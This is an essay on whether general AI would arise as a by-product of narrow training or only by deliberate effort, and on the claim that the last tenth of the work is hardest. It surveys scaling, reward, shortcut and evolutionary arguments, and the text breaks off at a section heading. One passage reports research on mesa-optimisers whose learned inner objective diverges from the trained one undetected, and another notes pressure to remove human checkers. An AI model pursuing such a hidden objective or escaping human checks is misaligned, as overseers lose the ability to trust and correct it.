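# Whether general AI would arise by accident or only by deliberate effort, and the argument that the last ten percent is hardest

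## The two claims and how they fit together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means a computer system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Some forecasters expect it to appear as a by-product of training systems for narrower purposes. Others think it will exist only if somebody sets out to build it, a view stated in the title of Loukidelis's 2025 essay, *We Will Not Accidentally Create AGI*. People who hold this view often also claim that the last tenth of an engineering job takes most of the work (programmers know a joking version as the ninety-ninety rule), so an impressive partial system is weak evidence that the finished one is near. Either claim can be true while the other is false, because the first is about whether anyone has to intend general AI and the second is about how long it will take.

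### The terms

Historians often trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to the mid-2000s, when, according to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), researchers wanted a contrast with "narrow AI". A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks, because its developers built or trained it only for those. Chess programs and the software that steers driverless cars are both narrow systems.

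How general a system must be to count as general AI is still in dispute. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) requires the ability to do any task that humans can routinely perform. OpenAI has used a definition based on outperforming people at economically valuable work, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that this wording does not explicitly stress generality. The choice of definition affects whether general AI could arise by accident. A firm could conceivably meet an economic definition by automating one trade after another without ever aiming for generality, but it would be less likely to meet a test of versatility that way. General AI here means the standard in the opening sentence, unless a source uses its own.

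Most current AI systems learn from data. Their developers choose a quantity, called the training objective, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve that quantity. For a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, the objective in the first and longest phase of training is accuracy in predicting the next word of existing text. A by-product is an ability the system gains that was not part of the objective. For example, arithmetic is a by-product if a model trained only to predict words turns out to be able to add.

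Deliberate pursuit is work whose stated aim is general ability, whether developers design that ability directly or expect it to come out of training.

### Four meanings of "by accident"

In ordinary speech an accident is something nobody wanted or expected. Applied to general AI, the phrase covers at least four situations.

The purest accident would be one in which nobody wants or expects general ability and it forms anyway. This is hard to picture for a single machine. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes a more concrete route through groups of AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals on their own by using software and communicating with each other. No agent in the group is general, but the agents have complementary skills. By trading and dividing up work, the group may manage what no member can, much as prices in a financial market combine information that no single trader has.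 The paper calls the result a "patchwork" AGI and presents it as a possibility. It also mentions fully automated firms, but somebody would have to set those up on purpose, so only the version in which agents trade in a market would be a pure accident.

General AI could also come as a surprise, when a team trains a system for a narrower job and discovers that it can do far more than the job required. The team may even hope to build general AI some day, but did not expect it from this work. This differs from a pure accident because a particular group of people has the system and can test it.

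General AI could also arise as a foreseen by-product, where developers choose a narrow training objective, such as predicting the next word, because they expect general ability to follow. Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) reports that many of the people recently won over to AGI by the success of deep neural networks believed that improving current systems, even if they are narrow, would probably lead step by step to general AI. If someone trains a larger model for that reason and turns out to be right, the result is not an accident in any ordinary sense, even though general ability was never part of the objective.

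The last route is part-by-part design, in which people assemble general ability from components. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) is a recent example. It treats language models as a necessary base that completes patterns quickly and without reflection, and proposes adding a layer that binds those patterns to constraints, checks how the system uses them and preserves its state between steps. The highest level of that layer coordinates agents and determines when to assert an answer, revise it or refuse. Whoever combines the components has thought about general AI, but people sometimes classify this route as accidental too, because the engineers who made the components may not have.

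Many arguments stop once the parties say which of these they mean. Two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether language models gained their wide range of skills by accident, one saying yes because the objective was only to predict text, and the other saying no because the developers were hoping for it. The word "deliberate" is ambiguous in a similar way. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, argue that general AI needs focused, direct work and that purely statistical approaches are unlikely to produce it. They describe the large existing efforts, DeepMind's above all, as only "nominally" working on AGI. In their sense, hardly anyone was deliberately pursuing general AI in 2023, though DeepMind plainly was if the word also covers people who expect general AI to come from training.

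An older exchange shows how much of a dispute can be resolved this way, and what remains. It began on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in a thread called *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, started after the start-up Vicarious had raised $15 million. A commenter, named as billswift in a later reply, thought a working general AI was more likely to grow out of a working driverless car than out of an academic programme. He found it more plausible that someone would get there by improving the "judgement" of a narrow system that already worked. One reply compared this to deriving Legoland by generalising a single blue brick. Another said that current narrow systems were unlikely to generalise into AGI but contained parts that people could use to build it.

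Billswift had written about people working on a programme of improvement, whereas the two replies argue against a surprise, in which a car one day turns out to understand everything. Someone defending him described the mechanism as adding a new module for each new problem and a supervisory module to arbitrate between them. That is part-by-part design, and the critic who offered narrow systems as a source of parts had already partly conceded it.

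Two disagreements remain. The first is about transfer, or whether progress on one task helps with another. One opponent wrote that you can add walking and guitar-playing modules to a self-driving car, but when somebody needs to talk to it you must build a conversation module, and having the car makes that no easier. The second is about how much understanding driving requires. One participant held that it needs only a limited understanding of the world. Another answered that the narrow domain sits inside a complicated world, and that sooner or later a developer will notice that the car serves passengers better if it understands how the trip fits into their wider concerns. On that account, general AI could result from many small extensions, each made deliberately because it was useful, without anyone intending the overall result. This is probably the most realistic version of a pure accident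 in the thread, and it does not require the car to do anything strange.

### The combined argument, premise by premise

People who join the deliberate-effort claim to the last-ten-percent claim are relying on something like this:

1. Work on narrow systems gets most of the way to general AI.
2. The part that remains is the hardest, and takes far more effort than its size suggests.
3. Only people who aim at general AI will get across that remaining part.
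4. Therefore general AI will come late, and it will not come as a surprise.

None of the three premises implies another, though it is easy to read each as support for the next. Sceptics about general AI often accept one and reject another.

For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They all either doubted that general AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought the movement gave AI safety too much weight. Only a quarter of them worked professionally with AI as more than a small part of the job. Trötzmüller didn't count how often each argument came up and said the sample was biased in many ways, so the interviews are useful for learning what forms the doubt takes, but not how common each form is. None of the interviewees explicitly says that general AI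 requires a deliberate project or that the last tenth takes most of the work.

Some interviewees came close to this argument. One complained that people worried about AI point to powerful narrow systems, imagine a general version, and understate how hard it is to get from one to the other. This resembles the second premise, but the speaker never grants that narrow work has covered most of the distance. Another interviewee denied that it has, saying that statistical learning is necessary for general AI but not sufficient, and that the field was no closer to finding what is missing than it had been five years before. If that is right, narrow work has not brought the field ninety percent of the way. The same person then suggested that human intelligence may be the consequence of our having been "placed in an environment and left to run for a long time", which would make it a by-product. The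 missing ingredient could therefore arise without anyone looking for it.

The deliberate-effort claim is clearest in one interviewee's remark about self-improvement, that developers train an AI to get better at one thing and it gets better at that thing. Taken strictly, this rules out by-products, so general ability would require training aimed at generality. Another interviewee thought that general AI must wait until scientists understand the brain, which assumes that it has to be designed part by part. But one of the doubters admitted being surprised by how much came out of "fancy nonlinear functions" of training data, which is at least a small concession to the view that general AI could arise by accident.

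*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to the combined argument. It says that making existing models larger will not produce AGI, and that researchers must first solve six problems, including continual learning, hierarchical planning and reliability. General AI is then as far off as those solutions. But the post also says that language models have made no progress on any of the six, so it departs from premise 1 while still concluding that general AI will arrive late.

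The second premise is not about intention. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, said that optimists working on the technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. His example was his own Tesla, which appeared to do everything but still had a long way to go in reliability. This is the last-ten-percent argument, made by someone central to the effort to produce general ability through training. But sellers of narrow products all work on reliability anyway, so their engineers might complete the hardest part while only trying to reduce complaints.

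The roboticist Rodney Brooks made another argument about timing in his 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He reasoned that a human-level AI should be able to drive, so general AI cannot arrive before driverless cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless-car project, expected the cars to spread onto the roads over 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that most forecasts of general AI were wildly optimistic. His argument depends on how general AI is defined, since a system might do most intellectual tasks but be unable to drive. Even if general AI does not arrive until 2300, the date Brooks gave in his talks at the time, it could still arise by accident.

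Even "late" doesn't follow from premise 2 alone, because the premise gives a share of the effort and no dates. Suppose a job has run for twenty years and the remaining part will take nine times the effort spent so far (both figures are invented). At a constant yearly effort, the rest would take another 180 years. If effort has been doubling every year and continues to do so, the total spent also doubles every year and reaches ten times its present size in log₂ 10, or about 3.3, years.

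The third premise can be true even if the second is false. Perhaps the last step is small and requires few resources, just one good idea about how to connect existing parts, but only someone looking for it will take it. General AI would then need deliberate effort but could still come soon.

Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension. Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" is that systems with broad scope and strong generalisation differ in kind from narrow ones. Anyone who accepts this has reason to think that general AI needs its own research programme, but also to doubt that narrow work gets most of the way there. Anyone who thinks narrow work has already brought us nine-tenths of the way has to explain why more of it won't cover the rest. There may be an explanation, but it has to be something other than the difficulty of the last part.

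The remaining phrase, "not as a surprise", does not follow from premise 3. Even if somebody intends to build general AI, there may be nobody who knows when it is about to work. A participant in the LessWrong thread found it hard to imagine how one could tell in advance that a dangerous system had a high chance of working, when thousands of ambitious AGI projects would fail. The second premise makes this worse, because if partial success is a poor guide to how near the goal is, the builders can't rely on it either.

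### What depends on the answer

Whether general AI requires deliberate effort matters for warning time and regulation. If only developers who pursue general AI can build it, a government can at least ask them what they are trying to do. It also makes sense to propose, as the title of *What if we just didn't build AGI* does, that the people who could build it decide not to. If developers foresee general AI as a by-product of other work, they still intend it, but their training run may look just like one for a more modest product. A rule about aims would have to treat the two runs differently because of what the developers hoped.

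A rule based on developers' intentions cannot catch general AI that arises purely by accident, and some tests of ability would miss it too. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which an operator who only improves how agents communicate can tip the group into coordinated work it could not do before. The individual agents don't change, so testing them one at a time would not detect the group's new ability. Real groups of agents may not behave like the model, but a regulator who took the possibility seriously would have to test the group as a whole.

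## Arguments in principle for and against general ability as a by-product

Some arguments about whether general ability would arise as a by-product concern what a system must be able to do to score very well on its training objective, and whether training is likely to produce those abilities. They don't depend on how any particular AI system has behaved.

### What it takes to predict text

The best-known argument in favour is about language models. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who follows AI research, made it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest neural network anyone had trained. When people write, they rely on logic, knowledge of how objects behave and guesses about what other people think, all of which leave regularities in the text. A program can pick up the crude regularities by counting letters and words. To keep improving, it has to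 capture subtler ones, and Branwen argued that it can ultimately do that only by modelling whatever produced them.

He gave rough figures for the stages in bits per character, which measure how uncertain the model is about each character before seeing it. A program that guesses blindly needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and the space occur lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist, with some punctuation and plurals, lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", gets it below 3. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time, while people themselves reach about 0.7.

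Branwen thought that most of what we call intelligence lies in the last of these gaps. A model that has not closed it will predict that ice cream melts in a freezer, or describe someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead. Fixing such mistakes barely reduces the model's average prediction error. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, rather than choosing at random, reduces it by less than 0.02 bits per character, and fixing subtler mistakes reduces it by far less.

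The by-product argument therefore contains its own version of the last-ten-percent claim. On Branwen's figures, a model that has come nine-tenths of the way from blind guessing to human performance scores about 1.4 bits. At that level, its text sounds human for a few sentences and then becomes incoherent, so the score makes the model seem closer to human intelligence than it is.

The argument shows only that a model that predicted text as well as people do, in every context, would have to do something equivalent to understanding it. It doesn't show that training can produce such a model, as Branwen acknowledged. The thesis had long felt to him "too much like a magic trick". Theorists already have algorithms that solve every problem in principle but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Text prediction might also fail in practice: learning to reason might take more text than exists,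 the model might use all its capacity to absorb facts, or current designs might stop improving while they still perform poorly.

Branwen changed his mind because of GPT-3. Its error kept falling at the rate OpenAI had expected from smaller models, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to. This empirical evidence only partly answers the theoretical doubt. Branwen could extrapolate how far a larger model's error would fall, but neither he nor anyone he knew of could predict which abilities would come with the drop.

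### Rewards, and plans that nobody specified

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a parallel argument about systems that act in their 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to get more of it. Their hypothesis, as Vamplew, Smith and colleagues summarise it in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), is that maximising reward is enough to account for all of intelligence, including perception, language, social skill and generalisation. *Reward is Enough* gives the example of a kitchen robot whose reward is how healthily its user eats. To earn much reward, the robot would have to recognise food, remember what is in the cupboard and work out what its user is willing to eat, although the reward doesn't directly measure any of these abilities.

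This differs from an older idea of Sutton's, that every goal can be expressed as maximising the total of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues distinguish the two in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), because the older idea is about what goals are and the other is about which abilities will appear. The older idea has exceptions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some environments have tasks that no standard reward, which ignores the history of events, can express. The paper leaves open whether reward can produce the right kind of thinking as well as the right behaviour. A by-product of training would have to include both for the system to cope with tasks it has not met.

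A blunter objection is that the hypothesis is too vague to be proved wrong. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that Silver and his co-authors offer no specific evidence, and only repeat that reward would suffice because the solutions we observe are consistent with it. The objection has some merit, because any ability a successful agent turns out to have can be described afterwards as having served the reward. The hypothesis predicts something only once we know the environment. An agent rewarded for winning a board game can get all of its reward with one narrow skill, whereas the kitchen robot probably can't. Whether general ability emerges therefore depends mostly on how rich the environment is, and somebody has to build or find a rich one.

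Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward number cannot represent several conflicting aims. Suppose an agent must choose between three plans, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and 4 for each (the figures are invented). If the designer adds up the two scores with any weights that sum to one, at least one of the lopsided plans gets 5 or more while the balanced plan gets 4, so the agent never chooses the balanced plan. The designer could fix this case by using the lower of the two scores as the reward, which is still one number. But no single number can represent some preferences, such as a rule that safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent that has only seen one combined number will generalise badly to new tasks, because it has no information to draw on when its goals change.

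They grant, however, that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and at least the beginnings of language. Their own biological evidence also suggests a reply to their objection. Evolution, they write, optimises only for reproductive fitness, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain. A process with one measure of success can apparently create a system with many internal ones. If so, their objection concerns how a general agent would have to work internally, and does not rule out that training on a single number might produce one.

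In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described how such inner machinery could appear. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by some objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible settings of a network's numbers, but most of the networks it finds are not. An image classifier is no more an optimiser than a bottle cap, which holds water in because a person designed it to, not because it searches for ways to do so. But if searching through plans helps with the task, training may find a network that does this, even if its programmers never intended it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below".

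The network's inner objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors or for the red objects, and it would navigate just as skilfully either way. Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which training finds mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood. Planning is also only one component of general AI, so even a confirmed mesa-optimiser could be a narrow system, such as a network that plans routes through mazes and can do nothing else.

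Carlsmith (2021) argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that training a language model to predict text could, with enough sophistication, result in internal planning based on a broad model of the world, and that its designers might be unable to tell this had happened. The more useful planning is across different tasks, the more often one would expect it to appear. However, his main reason for expecting such systems was that people will want them and build them on purpose.

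Carlsmith also gave a warning that applies to everything above. People have often predicted that a machine will need a certain ability to do a task because humans use that ability to do it, and he thinks such predictions have a poor record. One might have expected automated driving to require a lot of big-picture understanding, but the cars of 2021 had little. Branwen's argument avoids this problem only in the limit where the model matches people on every text. Short of that, a system may have found another way to get the same score.

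### The cheapest way to a high score

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the engineer François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are hard to generalise to. He argued that skill alone proves little about intelligence, because developers with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can make a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has almost no power to generalise. A training objective that measures skill will then produce skill by whatever route is easiest. If that is right, anyone who wants a system that can take on unfamiliar tasks has to train and test for that ability directly, which makes general AI a deliberate project.

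Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that such a broad notion reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests built on the definition, which are abstract visual puzzles, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than intelligence. Neither objection affects Chollet's argument about shortcuts, which holds under any definition that requires a system to handle tasks it was not prepared for.

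One reply is that a system may take an enormous amount of data to produce and yet, once finished, pick up new tasks from a handful of examples, much as evolution took a very long time to produce people who learn quickly. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its input is at least a modest case of this. Chollet would count all the training data when judging the system's efficiency, but someone who only wants to know what the finished system can do has no reason to.

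The more important reply is that the cheapest route is not always the narrow one. It depends on how many tasks the system has to handle. A toy model, with invented figures, shows how. Suppose a separate solution costs *c* for each task. A general mechanism costs *g* once, plus a smaller amount *a* to apply it to each task. The costs stand for whatever training has to economise on, such as the capacity of the network. For *n* tasks, separate solutions cost *nc* in total and the general mechanism costs *g* + *na*, so the general mechanism is cheaper when

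*n* > *g* / (*c* − *a*).

With *c* = 10, *a* = 2 and *g* = 400, the threshold is 400/8, or 50 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Cost of separate solutions | Cost with a general mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 420 |
| 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,400 |

Branwen gave an example with the same structure. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a method for adding would take up, so when there is little data, memorising takes less space. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and a model that tried would grow so large that a smaller model that had learned to add would outperform it.

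The formula doesn't include what the developer wants. If a laboratory wants general AI but trains its system on 20 tasks, separate solutions total 200 and the general mechanism 440, so 20 separate skills have the lower total. If a firm only wants a better way to complete people's sentences, but trains on text that happens to involve 1,000 kinds of task, the total for the general mechanism is less than a quarter of the total for separate solutions. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher whom Branwen quotes, gave a similar account of some systems that had, to his team's surprise, learned how to learn. He said "You can't stop it", provided that the system has a memory, reinforcement learning shapes how it uses that memory, and the tasks are interrelated.

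Intention still matters indirectly, since people who want general ability have a reason to pay for varied training. But a firm that trains on internet text gets variety even if it didn't seek it, and doesn't have to pay to create it, because people already wrote that text for one another.

The model's largest omission is whether training can find the general mechanism, however efficient that mechanism would be. Networks learn through small adjustments that each improve the score a little. If half of a general mechanism is useless, training may settle on separate solutions and never reach the general one. Branwen accepted that memorised fragments and superficial patterns are the quickest things to learn, but argued that a big network holds a vast number of smaller candidate models at once. A general one may therefore already exist in rudimentary form and gain ground as the examples accumulate,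 perhaps quite suddenly. This is a reason to think training can find general mechanisms, but it doesn't establish for which abilities it will.

The model also requires the system to solve every task, whereas real training lets it fail and lose a little score. Suppose the penalty for failing is 3 per task. That is less than the 10 for a separate solution, so the general mechanism has to beat 3 instead of 10, which raises the threshold from 50 tasks to 400. If the penalty is 2 or less, the general mechanism is never the better option. This is a real difficulty for Branwen's argument, because the errors that reveal a lack of understanding add only tiny fractions of a bit to a text predictor's loss. It also explains why he needed such large amounts of data and computing power to make the argument plausible.

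Finally, the mechanism only has to work across the training tasks. The agent in the red-door mazes, for example, had learned something that worked in every maze it was trained on.

### Many tools, or many services

Robin Hanson, an economist, thinks intelligence falls between the toy model's two extremes of complete separation and complete generality. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that the key to being smart is having many tools, none of them fully general. He reasoned by analogy with industry, schools and on-the-job learning, where he thinks most of the value comes from many specific tools and little from the most general ones. He said innovation follows the same pattern, with many small improvements and an occasional big one, and he sees no reason for intelligence to be different.

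Hanson suspected that people who expect a few powerful principles are generalising from academic life, where they admire simple theories, and from their image of a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann. They assume that he had a handful of very good things in his head rather than a hundred thousand slightly better ones. Hanson said that examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would count against his own view, as would evidence of important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates.

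A small change to the toy model gives his result. Suppose 1,000 tasks fall into 100 families of ten, and a tool for one family takes 40 units of resources to acquire and 2 more to apply to each task. Tools for every family then take 6,000 units (4,000 to acquire and 2,000 to apply), against 10,000 for separate solutions. If a mechanism that works for every family takes 400 units to acquire, the total is only 2,400. If it takes 10,000, the total is 12,000, and training that minimises resource use will stop at the tools. Which case is closer to reality depends on how much the families have in common, and people who believe in a simple essence of intelligence are in effect betting that they have a lot in common.

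If Hanson is right, a team writing its tools by hand has a very long job ahead. Training could still collect the tools, because a learning process can acquire thousands of small regularities without anyone listing them. Branwen's picture of a network as a crowd of smaller models resembles a toolbox. Such a system could also handle some new tasks by combining its tools. Hanson thinks the human brain applies many of its modules to each task, and even twenty tools used three at a time give 1,140 combinations. The system would still need some way of choosing the right three.

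Hanson's view makes it less likely that general AI would come as a surprise, since abilities would arrive a few at a time. It also lends some support to the last-ten-percent claim. He told AI Impacts that we could not yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve, even with as much computing hardware as an insect has. He thought most of an insect's intelligence lay in doing many little things robustly in a complicated environment, rather than in the core functions that AI researchers might say they can reproduce. If so, reproducing those core functions would not mean that the job was mostly done.

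Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited job, so that no single general agent need exist. Carlsmith gives an example of how such services might replace even a chief executive. One system predicts how a plan will affect the company's earnings, another proposes plans, a third estimates whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into smaller jobs. Together they pursue the company's long-term interests, though none does so alone. Carlsmith points out that this is not an accident, because somebody designed the combination to plan.

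There are economic reasons to expect such an arrangement. Specialisation is profitable in factories and may be in software, and many useful jobs, such as translation, don't seem to need an agent that makes its own plans. Carlsmith also lists pressures in the other direction. People who check the work of fast machines slow the machines down, so firms will be tempted to remove the checkers. Automating jobs one at a time also requires training data for each, and most jobs may not have much. The cheapest way to automate a great many jobs might be to build one system that learns new ones from very little data. The reasoning is the same as in the toy model, with a firm's budget in place of a network's capacity, and a company could arrive at general ability while trying only to reduce its costs.

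Drexler's argument is mainly about what form general ability would take. Like the patchwork of trading agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*, the services could be general as a whole, provided they can produce new services for unfamiliar tasks.

### Problems that nobody was aiming at

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who has worked for decades on common sense, made the most direct argument for deliberate effort. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he listed three barriers. Researchers did not know how to give computers a basic understanding of the everyday world, they did not know how to represent the meaning of language and images, and they had no good theory of learning. He did not think the deep learning work of the time (training large neural networks from raw data to finished output) was particularly aimed at these problems, and thought it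 unlikely to solve them without a major change of direction. Even after such a change, he expected the solutions to take decades.

It seems fair to say that the field was not aiming at common sense. But if the by-product argument is right, it doesn't follow that the field would not get it. On Branwen's account, a text predictor that hasn't learned what freezers do will score slightly worse every time a freezer comes up, so the objective favours common sense even if no developer has it in mind. Davis could answer that the loss is too small to matter, and the toy model shows that this is a reasonable answer. But the disagreement would then be about amounts of data and sizes of error, which researchers can measure, rather than about what they intended.

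Davis named results that would impress him, including a program that could answer science questions chosen to be easy for people and hard for computers, and one that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. Language models have since become good at answering questions about stories through the kind of training he thought was misdirected. This weakens the inference from "nobody is working on it" to "it won't happen". It doesn't settle whether the models have common sense as Davis meant it, since Chollet's worry about shortcuts applies to reading tests too.

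### Choosing the process but not the result

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a machine-learning researcher then at Uber and the University of Wyoming, proposed a research programme that is only partly deliberate. He contrasted it with what he called the manual approach, which he thought most of the field was following without saying so. In the manual approach, researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as forms of memory, attention and planning, and a group later has to combine them all.

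Clune thought that people greatly underestimated the difficulty of that second phase. There may be dozens or hundreds of building blocks, while the most ambitious combinations he knew of used about six to thirteen. A component that works well with some partners may fail with others, and fifty components already make 1,225 pairs. Faults in such a machine would be very hard to find because each part is itself a network that nobody fully understands. He expected the job to need an effort like the Apollo programme, in a profession that rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year. This applies the last-ten-percent argument to part-by-part design, where the hardest work would be combining the parts at the end.

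Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, a process that learns as much as possible of what the manual approach would build by hand. It would search for the structure of the network and the rules by which the network learns, and generate the environments in which it learns. His optimism came from the history of computer vision, where researchers began by programming everything themselves. They then designed the features by hand and let the machine learn how to use them, and from about 2012 they let it learn the whole system, which worked better and applied to more tasks. He expected that the machinery of learning would also come to be learned instead of designed by hand. On balance, he thought this path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain.

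The researchers Clune describes would be pursuing general AI openly, so their success would refute the claim that somebody must first work out how general intelligence functions, but not the claim that nobody will create it by accident. Clune thought the process would probably produce a complex machine that its makers did not understand and would want to take apart afterwards to learn how it worked. Like people who train language models in the hope of general ability, they would have to wait and see what the process produced.

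Clune considered generating the environments the hardest part of the programme, and it was also the part researchers had studied least. In the toy model, this means raising the number of tasks on purpose, and deliberate effort would make the most difference here if varied training material did not already exist. Clune had no example of a machine that had carried out the whole programme. His evidence that it was possible was that evolution, which he called a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", had produced the human mind.

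## What human evolution shows

Clune relied on an old argument. Natural selection has no goal and keeps whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce. It nevertheless produced people who can prove theorems and fly aircraft, although it never selected for either ability. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this as grounds for optimism about AI in 1976. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too.

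Moravec and Chalmers concluded from human evolution that engineers could build human-level AI. The same evidence shows that a search process can produce general intelligence by accident, because natural selection favored only reproductive success and human intelligence was a by-product.

Even so, selection did reward human intelligence. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, summarises two accounts of how the human brain grew. One is that primates needed bigger brains to manage complicated social relationships. The other is that a richer diet allowed a smaller gut, which freed energy for the brain. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its resting energy. Intelligence was worth that energy in our ancestors' setting, but it isn't in every setting. Horseshoe crabs, as Klotz points out, have lasted for over 450 million years without anything like it. Crabs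 and people were subject to the same kind of selection, so the difference must have come from their circumstances, just as the kitchen robot needed more abilities than the board-game player to earn its reward.

### Why our own existence proves so little

We can't tell from evolution's one success how often such a search succeeds. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) considers the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of a planet that did would find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if it happened almost everywhere, because the other planets would have no one to observe the failure.

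An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the way one handles this. A suitable planet produces intelligent life with probability 0.1 on the easy hypothesis and 10⁻¹⁰ on the hard one. Suppose that both hypotheses start out equally likely, that the universe has 10¹² suitable planets, and that every inhabited planet has the same number of observers. We should then expect 10¹¹ inhabited planets if the easy hypothesis is true and 100 if the hard one is. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, here 1 to 1, by the ratio of the weights that the evidence gives to the two hypotheses.

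| How to treat the evidence | Weight for easy | Weight for hard | Odds of easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth is a planet picked at random | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | a billion to 1 |
| Self-sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 10¹¹ | 100 | a billion to 1 |

The first row is the naive calculation, and it is wrong unless someone chose Earth before knowing whether it had people on it.

The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers of your kind who actually exist. All of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Finding yourself on such a planet therefore has probability 1 either way, and you learn nothing. (This requires a universe big enough to contain somebody even on the hard hypothesis, which is practically certain with 100 inhabited planets expected.)

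Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. The easy hypothesis implies a billion times as many such observers as the hard one, so it ends up a billion times as likely.

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss in which God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Self-sampling implies that someone who knows only this setup and that they exist should think heads and tails equally likely, while self-indication implies that they should favour tails by 100 to 1. Many people object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Self-indication also implies, more strangely, that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it.

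People who accept the self-indication assumption can therefore conclude that undirected search finds intelligence fairly reliably, though perhaps some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system. Everyone else needs evidence from facts that our existence doesn't guarantee.

### Crows and octopuses

Other animals provide some evidence about how likely the innovations behind human intelligence were to evolve. Each one must have happened at least once among our ancestors, however unlikely it was, or we wouldn't exist. But our existence doesn't require any of them to have happened in other lineages too.

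The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a simple nervous system to this level of problem solving was probably not extraordinarily hard. This supports the by-product claim, because selection produced flexible problem solving several times even though it was not a goal.

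This evidence leaves both the early and the late steps toward general intelligence uncertain. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. As for the late steps, no crow or octopus has general intelligence. Their brains may work in ways that evolution could not have extended to the human level, just as chess programs beat people with methods that are little use for anything else.

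In slides on the same subject, Shulman reduces this to three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily from such animals, it may be a hard further step, or the common ancestor may have happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. If the second is true, a version of the last-ten-percent problem applied to evolution too.

### From apes to people

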